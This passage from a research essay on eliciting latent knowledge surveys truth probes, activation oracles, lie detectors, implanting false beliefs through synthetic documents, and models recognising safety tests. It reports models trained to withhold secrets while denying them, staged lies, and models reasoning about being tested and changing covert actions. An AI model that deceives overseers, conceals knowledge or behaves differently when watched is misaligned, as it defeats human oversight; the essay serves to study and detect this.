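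A probe that reports Alice's opinion looks like the human simulator that the critics fear, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may simply check whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice. A further experiment makes this simpler explanation less likely. The prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, and the probes had to classify a new text on which she had given no opinion. On company texts, nearly half the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. These probes differed from the other contrast-consistent probes only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

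Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. Correct labels can therefore keep a probe from learning a distraction like Alice's opinion when the labeled questions are of the same kind as the test questions. The problem is harder when labels exist only for easier questions.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that situation directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material without further labels. They compared it with unsupervised probes and with prompting methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta.

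Their first set of tests adds features that are more prominent than truth. In one, the model sees a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and one of the two, chosen at random, has a distracting feature, such as extra punctuation, an unusual tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. In another, statements from a fact-checking website have two unrelated labels, accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt asked for accuracy. With comments from a news site, they also tended to find toxicity, whichever label the prompt asked for.

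The second set of tests concerns rare events. The probe must detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on unlabelled examples that are 50%, 99% or 100% harmless. This resembles the vault, where nearly every recording shows an ordinary day. The third set mixes mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good reporter would give confident answers about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the opinions.

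No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and every existing method did significantly worse than on datasets without them. Canavan and colleagues then tried training probes on easy labels and unlabelled hard questions together, and combining several unsupervised probes in the hope that one tracked the truth. Both helped in some cases but not consistently. These results weaken the hope that constructed cases only need to teach a reporter what people are asking about. The labelled number comparisons had correct answers and a clear meaning, but they were not enough to make the probe track accuracy when political leaning was more prominent.

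Probes can also fail after changes that seem trivial to people. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But when "not" was added to the same facts, probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes on the middle layers handled negation correctly. Someone who tested only statements without "not" could not have known which layers would fail.

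*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found mixed results. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a form of lying the paper calls "expectation inverted" scored about 0.28 on other data, so they ranked a false case above a true one about 72% of the time. All the probes scored over 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on.

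A single probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. The model therefore contained a general representation of truth that training on a narrow dataset failed to find. More varied constructed cases should help, provided people can label them. In the same study, probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types better in base models than in chat models, which are further trained to act as assistants. A reporter that works at one stage of development might therefore stop working at a later one.

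Researchers disagree about how general these representations are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes on three small language models performed worse when moved to a new task. Probes that pointed in similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, and the paper concludes that differences in direction cause the failures. But that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, so other causes could matter too.

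*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a case that favours the optimists. When Llama 3.1 8B was tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on the locations of cities scored 0.62 when classifying statements about medical treatments, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Probes trained on word definitions transferred better, which the paper attributes to the wider range of subjects that definitions cover.

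These results are hard to reconcile with any simple rule about what reporters learn. Reporters trained on easy cases sometimes work on hard ones, but a high score on familiar data is a poor guide to when they will. In all these studies, people already knew which statements were true.

### Models trained to explain activations

A probe gives a single score, so it can't answer an open question about what happened in the vault. Karvonen and colleagues introduced a more flexible reporter in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. It is the existing system closest to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

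*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how an activation oracle works. Researchers slightly fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original model on some text and record its activations. They then insert these activations into the copy's input at placeholder positions and add a question. The copy produces a probability for each possible answer *y*, given the question *q* and the activations *z*.

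The oracle's training data matters for the dispute about constructed cases because someone has to supply the answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the training data mixture for a recent oracle based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Training task | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| Questions about the model's user | 37.5% |
| Predicting the text around an activation, on ordinary web pages | 37.5% |
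| Predicting the model's reply | 20% |
| Predicting the next step in the model's written reasoning | 5% |

The last three tasks make up 62.5% of the data. Their answers come from records of what a web page or a model contained, so nobody has to judge what is true. Training ran for 4,500 steps with 64 examples each, so these tasks supplied about 180,000 examples.

Training an oracle to predict text avoids part of the problem with constructed cases. If an activation holds information that affects the next sentence, training rewards the oracle for using it, even if nobody understands that information. But the oracle learns to predict what a web page or a model would say, and both often repeat human beliefs, whether or not they are true. An oracle trained on a vault's text records could predict a reassuring report even when the diamond is gone.

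Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their oracles could go beyond their training. In one task, another model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the oracle had to name the word from that model's activations. In another, the oracle had to discover that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned, meaning it had acquired aims its developers did not intend. The information the oracles had to describe was missing from the text, and they had seen no activations from fine-tuned models during training. But the researchers chose the secret word and carried out the fine-tuning, so they knew both answers.

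*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle for a more abstract question, whether a model believes it is being tested or in real use. It takes activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and presents the two options in both orders because an oracle may be biased towards the last one. These precautions help to distinguish answers based on the activations from answers based on the oracle's biases, but here too, the researchers built the model being studied.

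Oracles also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that can no longer report particular concepts. An oracle that doesn't mention a theft may just be unable to describe one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers from oracles for Qwen3 models were too generic to check.

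The same paper describes a way to reduce invented answers by sampling several and keeping only those on which enough samples agree. This should remove random errors, but it would not help with a human simulator, which would repeat the same wrong answer across samples. The paper also cites work in which a probe, a simple model trained on a language model's hidden states, could predict whether an answer was correct, although the language model's stated confidence revealed almost nothing about this. A model's verbal explanation can therefore leave out information that a probe can find.

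An alternative is to train the reporter inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona with access to the model's internal states, arguing that models explain their own computations better than other models do. This may make more of the predictor's knowledge available, but the persona could still say what its trainers would expect instead of stating that knowledge.

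### Recovering planted secrets

Secrets are convenient tests because the experimenters know the answer and the investigator does not. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the descriptions. This makes the word more like latent knowledge than a fact the model was told. The word could be found both with methods that examined the model's internal workings and with methods that used only its text.

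A later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), studies three families of models that act on a secret but deny knowing it. One family gives replies suited to a female user while denying that it knows the user's gender. An auditor, itself a language model, tries to guess the secret using various methods.

In all three settings, the most effective methods involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model complete it, without examining the model's internals. The model often revealed the secret this way. This is useful for auditors, but it also shows that the model could already express the secrets in ordinary words and withheld them only because it was trained to deny them. An attack that depends on unfamiliar transistor physics would be harder to recover if the model had no words for it.

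Even if a model resisted every current method, that would not settle whether reporters learn the truth or the constructor's model of it. The model's secret would be hidden from the auditor, but people would easily understand it once they heard it.

### Where the correct answers come from

The experiments left different things out of the training labels, but in every experiment the correct answers came from sources that people understood.

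| Study | What the training labels did not provide | Where the correct answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Correct answers where the supervisor was wrong | Existing datasets, puzzle solutions and people's preferences |
| Mallen and colleagues | Hard questions, and prompts that led to false answers | Arithmetic, facts about cities and books, and existing datasets |
| Roger and colleagues | Which good readings came from tampering | The contents of a Python list, reference programs and GPT-4's answers |
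| Canavan and colleagues | Answers to the hard questions | Existing datasets, including work by fact-checkers |
| *Activation Oracles* | Activations from fine-tuned models | The researchers' knowledge of the fine-tuning |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The secret itself | The researchers who planted it |

Mallen and colleagues say they did not use questions that defeat human experts because they would have had no correct answers to measure progress against. Their experiments are a form of "sandwiching", which keeps the questions within reach of experts. The chess puzzles Burns and colleagues used don't clearly lie beyond human ability either. A chess program can find a strong move that no person understands, but these puzzles had ratings based on people's attempts.

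The limit matters because a strong human simulator could also do well on such questions. If it and a direct translator would each get 90% of the test questions right, a score of 90% does not change the odds between them. Success on hard arithmetic or obscure cities shows that a reporter has not merely memorised its labels, but not that it would recognise an attack beyond the constructors' understanding.

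In current experiments, reporters often fail by learning something cruder than either translation or human simulation, such as a political leaning or a stray word. For example, a probe that reverses its answers when a sentence contains "not" fails on questions well within human knowledge, and it isn't simulating a person. People can find and correct these errors by testing more kinds of question, which makes them easier to deal with than human simulation. But the errors could make a reporter unsafe even if the critics' main argument were wrong.

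Researchers could test that argument more directly without going beyond human knowledge. They could give a constructor half of the 76 hard templates in Roger and colleagues' vault, have them label cases correctly using only those 38, and train a reporter on the cases. They could then test the reporter on tampering from the other 38. A strong simulator of that constructor would say the diamond was safe, while a direct translator would say it was gone if the predictor had recognised the tampering. The experimenters know all 76 templates, so they could score the answers. Human knowledge would still limit the experiment, but the constructor's knowledge would be smaller than the predictor's, which is the relation that matters.

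Even this test would probably make the reporter look better than it is. A language model's training data contains a great deal about what people believe, but almost nothing about someone who knows exactly 38 tricks for robbing a Python list. Simulating this constructor might therefore be harder than simulating an ordinary person, just as Burns and colleagues' student models had difficulty imitating a small language model. The researchers would need to train the predictor to forecast the constructor's judgements as well, so that a simulator was readily available.

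Experimenters could test a reporter on facts that no one yet knows by waiting for later events to reveal them. Suppose a model predicts from recordings of an engine which part will fail within a month. Engineers could train a reporter on faults they know how to diagnose, ask it about engines in which they can find nothing wrong, and wait a month to see whether it was right. The engineers' best inference would be that these engines were sound, so a run of correct warnings would be hard to explain as human simulation, provided that the reporter was answering the question and had not simply learned to forecast breakdowns. That condition would be difficult to check, and the method works only for faults that eventually become visible. If a thief permanently deceived every instrument, no later event would show whether the reporter was right.

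## Second disputed point: do models treat fabricated cases as real?

Even if a constructor understands a case perfectly, the reporter may learn nothing about real events from it, because the model may detect that the case is invented. Suppose developers train a reporter on thousands of invented readings from Maxwell's nanobot sensor, each paired with a written description and footage of a wall with no sensor on it. The reporter could learn to say what the constructor meant whenever it detects these signs of invention. That rule fits every invented example but doesn't determine what the reporter will do with an ordinary recording without them. In Christiano's objection about sensors that don't exist, the missing sensor shows that the case is invented.

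A model could recognise that a case is invented and still learn from it, just as a child who knows that a problem about two trains is made up can still learn arithmetic that works for real trains. Researchers have studied both recognition and learning using false documents, staged lies and safety tests, but none of the studies below trains a reporter on invented sensor readings.

### Facts learned from invented documents

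In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to make language models believe false things. They first wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then listed the kinds of document in which the claim might appear, and planned, wrote and revised many examples of each. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 of these documents as though they were ordinary text from the internet.

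Haiku came to act on a wide range of false claims, though not the most absurd ones. Its behaviour also depended on the question. After reading that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, it used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of the false law and the real one and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply models hold such beliefs, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The model usually kept beliefs it had learned from documents, except for the least plausible, but often gave up beliefs that came only from a prompt.

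They also applied truth probes, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the false version as true and the original as false. The same happened when the false fact was only in the prompt, even though the model would abandon it under pressure. This is a problem for anyone who trains or tests a reporter on written scenarios, because a probe can apparently classify a statement as true because the text says so, which causes errors only when the text is wrong.

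In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether *any* probe could find the false facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 facts and tested them on the one left out.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes tell it from a true one? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
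| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The implanted true facts prevent a probe from succeeding just by detecting that a fact came from invented documents. For a reporter, however, we want to know whether the model can detect invention, because a model that can might apply a separate rule to invented cases. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probes' training, the probes detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, but all the later events and some of the earlier ones still passed as genuine.

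The invented documents did leave traces. One probe partly relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The documents also used words expressing surprise more often than web pages do. Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one.

Yet recognizing documents as synthetic did little to stop models from learning from them. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims.

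An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. The model trained on conversations that began by saying a set of facts was false and telling the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer believed any of the facts. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents, rather than conversations, weakened the beliefs but did not always prevent them.

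For invented readings, this suggests that the framing may matter more than whether the model can spot the invention. "Imagine a detector on the ceiling, and report what it shows" is close to an instruction to pretend. A reporter trained that way might answer questions about imaginary detectors very well but use none of those answers when asked where the diamond is. Developers could drop the word "imagine" and present each reading as an ordinary record, but then the footage of a bare ceiling would contradict it.

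The same results suggest a risk for developers who do get the model to treat their cases as real. Every claim in the table is false, yet the model accepted the plausible ones. If a constructor's invented readings rest on a plausible mistake about how microscopic robots behave, a model trained on them may well adopt the mistake, unless it contradicts something the model had already learned very well. Developers might limit the damage by freezing the predictor's parameters and training only the reporter. This would preserve what the predictor has learned about the world, but the reporter could still learn to give the mistaken answer.

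Constructors usually describe a case in the prompt instead of training a model on 40,000 documents about it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make models believe such prompts more strongly. For each of many false facts, a language model wrote a few hundred documents that assume the fact is true. Another model then learned to predict each document with the fact stated in a tagged block at the start, so that it would learn to treat whatever the block contained as true. The method produced stronger belief than a plain prompt, but the belief did not survive push-back over several turns, and models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact resisted push-back better. A model may therefore go along with a case described in its prompt while still being able to stop treating it as real.

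### Lies on request

Lie detectors also face this problem, because researchers seldom catch a model lying unprompted and so have to stage the lies. A common method gives a model pairs of instructions, one to answer honestly and one to deceive, and trains a probe on the model's activations to tell the two apart. The probe is a simple reporter, the staged lie is a constructed case, and the label comes from the researchers' instructions.

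Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such labels are often unreliable. In one example from MASK, a collection of prompts for measuring honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt that Gemini was trying to mislead anyone.

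Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to appear in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a comparison set from actual developers. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very commonly answered AI safety researcher. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, these questions may themselves have made the model suspicious, so its answers don't show that it had doubts while answering the president.

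A prompt can also change what a model believes, and a false answer that the model believes isn't a lie. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept that identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only after strong evidence or unusually forceful prompts. It did not keep the identity in the same way when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. After a MASK prompt, the remark "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always made it call itself Gemini again.

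The researcher labels the model "deceptive" in all these cases, but the model might be lying, acting, or honestly reporting a belief that the prompt gave it. The researcher is like the thief who records the diamond as gone because that was the plan. Someone can open the vault and correct the thief's record, but nobody has an equally good way to inspect a model's intentions. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the examples they would need to show that a detector works, though they do not claim that detectors trained on staged lies must fail on real ones.

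Some evidence now suggests that these probes learn to detect which instruction the model was given. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested them in a game where a model's own answers could be checked for lies, and the probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers. It also tested them on inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished models given the honest instruction from those given the deceptive one. A high score on the original task is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying.

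This is one of the clearest examples of a reporter learning what its constructors did instead of the fact they cared about. It is much cruder than human simulation, because the probe can pick up the instruction from the prompt without any model of its constructors. Removing the instruction from view, or checking each answer instead of assuming it followed the request, would deal with this particular failure.

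In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They take this to mean that the pairs capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular lies. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over earlier probes. Choosing the best probe for each kind, after seeing the results, improved it by 0.108. Tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could get close to that second figure if they knew in advance which kind of deception to expect, but the owners of the vault don't know what kind of attack they face.

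How well probes transfer between staged and natural cases also depends on which kind they were trained on. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that a model told on request with lies it told without being asked. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected requested ones almost perfectly. Probes trained on requested lies did worse on spontaneous ones, and when they also had to tell fabrication from omission, they did no better than chance. The two kinds of lie also differed in when the signal appeared. At the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, probes found little sign that a spontaneous lie was coming.

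A reporter has to make the harder of these two transfers, from cases that people arranged to events that nobody arranged. If the same asymmetry holds for sensors, a few real thefts uncovered later might be more useful than many invented readings. This is a guess based on one study of lying, but developers could test it with little effort on any instrument they can install.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which found that narrowly trained probes often fail elsewhere, includes a dataset that separates truth from what the listener expects. In most honesty tests, people expect to hear the truth, so a probe that detects expected statements will look like a truth detector. The paper's "expectation-inverted" prompts tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the listener expects falsehoods and a true statement is surprising. Probes trained on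 any one of five ordinary kinds of truth did poorly on these prompts, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect expectation. However, pretending to be a liar is an unusual task, and the pretending might explain the poor scores as much as the expectation does.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly tests eight earlier probes on a model that plays a character who asserts false things. All eight are linear classifiers, so the paper treats the comparison mainly as one between their training data. One probe, trained on bare statements about cities and translations, can perform poorly once the statements appear in a conversation.

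### How often models recognise a test

Among constructed cases, researchers have measured recognition most carefully on safety tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical need or to measure performance. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

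| Company | AUROC of models tested, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 for the oldest, 0.87 for the newest |
| Four open-source models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Li and colleagues set out to improve on an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, in which models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The newest model from each company did best, so later models will probably do better.

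These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which they did not test. Written reasoning gives a lower limit. In studies they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on one set of tests for scheming, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at rates that rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish tests from real use internally, in at least some layers.

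The scores also depended on which model had generated the transcript. Among real conversations, this explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, mostly because of writing style. Models from all three companies rated conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Replacing the last several messages with new ones from the judging model did not remove the effect. Scenarios and readings written by one AI system would presumably also have a recognizable style, which a reporter could use to tell them from real records.

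Models are far from perfect at recognising fabricated cases, though, and developers can benefit from the errors. Suppose that 15% of 10,000 invented cases pass as real. The reporter then applies whatever rule it uses for real recordings to 1,500 correctly labelled examples, and any wrong answers increase the loss. This protection shrinks as recognition improves, and if only 0.1% of cases pass, just ten such examples remain. The cases that pass are also likely to be ordinary ones, such as a microphone in a corridor, while a detector of microscopic robots will still look invented.

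Even when a model recognises a test, its answer does not always change. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews mixed evidence on this. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers. Experiments that adjusted awareness directly in a model's activations shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models.

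These measurements all concern how a model behaves when it classifies a situation as a test. For a reporter in training, identifying a case as fabricated could also affect which rule it learns. The closest evidence on learning is still the study of implanted facts, in which models identified documents as invented but learned from them anyway, unless instructed to pretend.

### An experiment on invented readings

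A direct test would need a quantity that the experimenters know, the predictor has learned, and the people who write the readings misunderstand. A simulation can supply one, such as the temperature inside a sealed box with a heater and a valve that releases coolant. Outside the box, the temperature affects how fast a lamp blinks, the pitch of a hum and how far a metal door bends. Training on many recordings would favor a predictor that tracks the temperature, because the temperature helps predict all three.

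The trainers, who could be people or a language model, get a manual that explains the heater but not the valve, the lamp, the hum or the door. They watch recordings of the box, which has no thermometer, and write down what one inside would have shown. The temperatures below are invented for illustration.

| Heater | Valve | True temperature | What the trainers expect | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
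| On | Shut | 80°C | 80°C | Training |
| Off | Shut | 20°C | 20°C | Training |
| On | Open | 30°C | 80°C | Test |
| Off | Open | 5°C | 20°C | Test |

All the training readings are correct, so they don't favour the truth over the trainers' understanding. In the test cases, the experimenters would score each answer as

(answer − expectation) / (true temperature − expectation).

A score of 1 means the reporter followed the temperature, and 0 means it followed the trainers. With the heater on and the valve open, an answer of 40°C scores (40 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.8. The experimenters should look at the individual scores as well as the average, since a reporter that follows each half the time would average 0.5, the same as one that always answers halfway between them.

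This alone would not show whether inventing the readings made any difference, so a second reporter should train on the same cases with a real thermometer in the box, visible on camera, giving the same numbers. If it scores 0.9 and the reporter trained on invented readings scores 0.2, the model has treated the invented readings differently. If both score 0.2, the problem is extending a rule from shut valves to open ones, which would also occur with real sensors. Two high scores would support the proposal, at least for a quantity this simple.

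A low score is informative only if the predictor represented the true temperature. The experimenters can check this by training a probe on the true temperatures in some open-valve cases and testing it on others. As in the test with half of the vault's tampering templates, they should also train the predictor to forecast what the trainers write, so that a simulator of the trainers is readily available.

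In one variation, one group of reporters could train on readings introduced with "imagine a thermometer", and another on the same numbers in an ordinary data file, to test whether pretending has the effect here that it had on implanted facts. In another, the trainers could write readings for some open-valve cases, which would be wrong, and the experimenters could add 5, 50 and 500 of these to 10,000 correct ones to see how many it takes to shift the answers towards the trainers' expectations. Because a language model would already know what thermometers measure, a further group could train on readings of an unexplained "quantity K". If answers follow the temperature only when the word "thermometer" appears, the reporter has learned very little from the invented readings.

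Maxwell's more ambitious sensors are harder to imagine than a thermometer. His telepathic sensor would need a simulated character whose program stores which box it intends to open. The trainers see which box the character opens and record that as its intention. In the test cases, the character sets off for box X, finds the way blocked by something the trainers can't see, and opens box Y. The program recorded X as the character's original intention. If the reporter is asked what the character intended before setting off and answers "Y", it has learned how the trainers infer intentions. If it answers "X", it has found something in the predictor that the trainers never saw.
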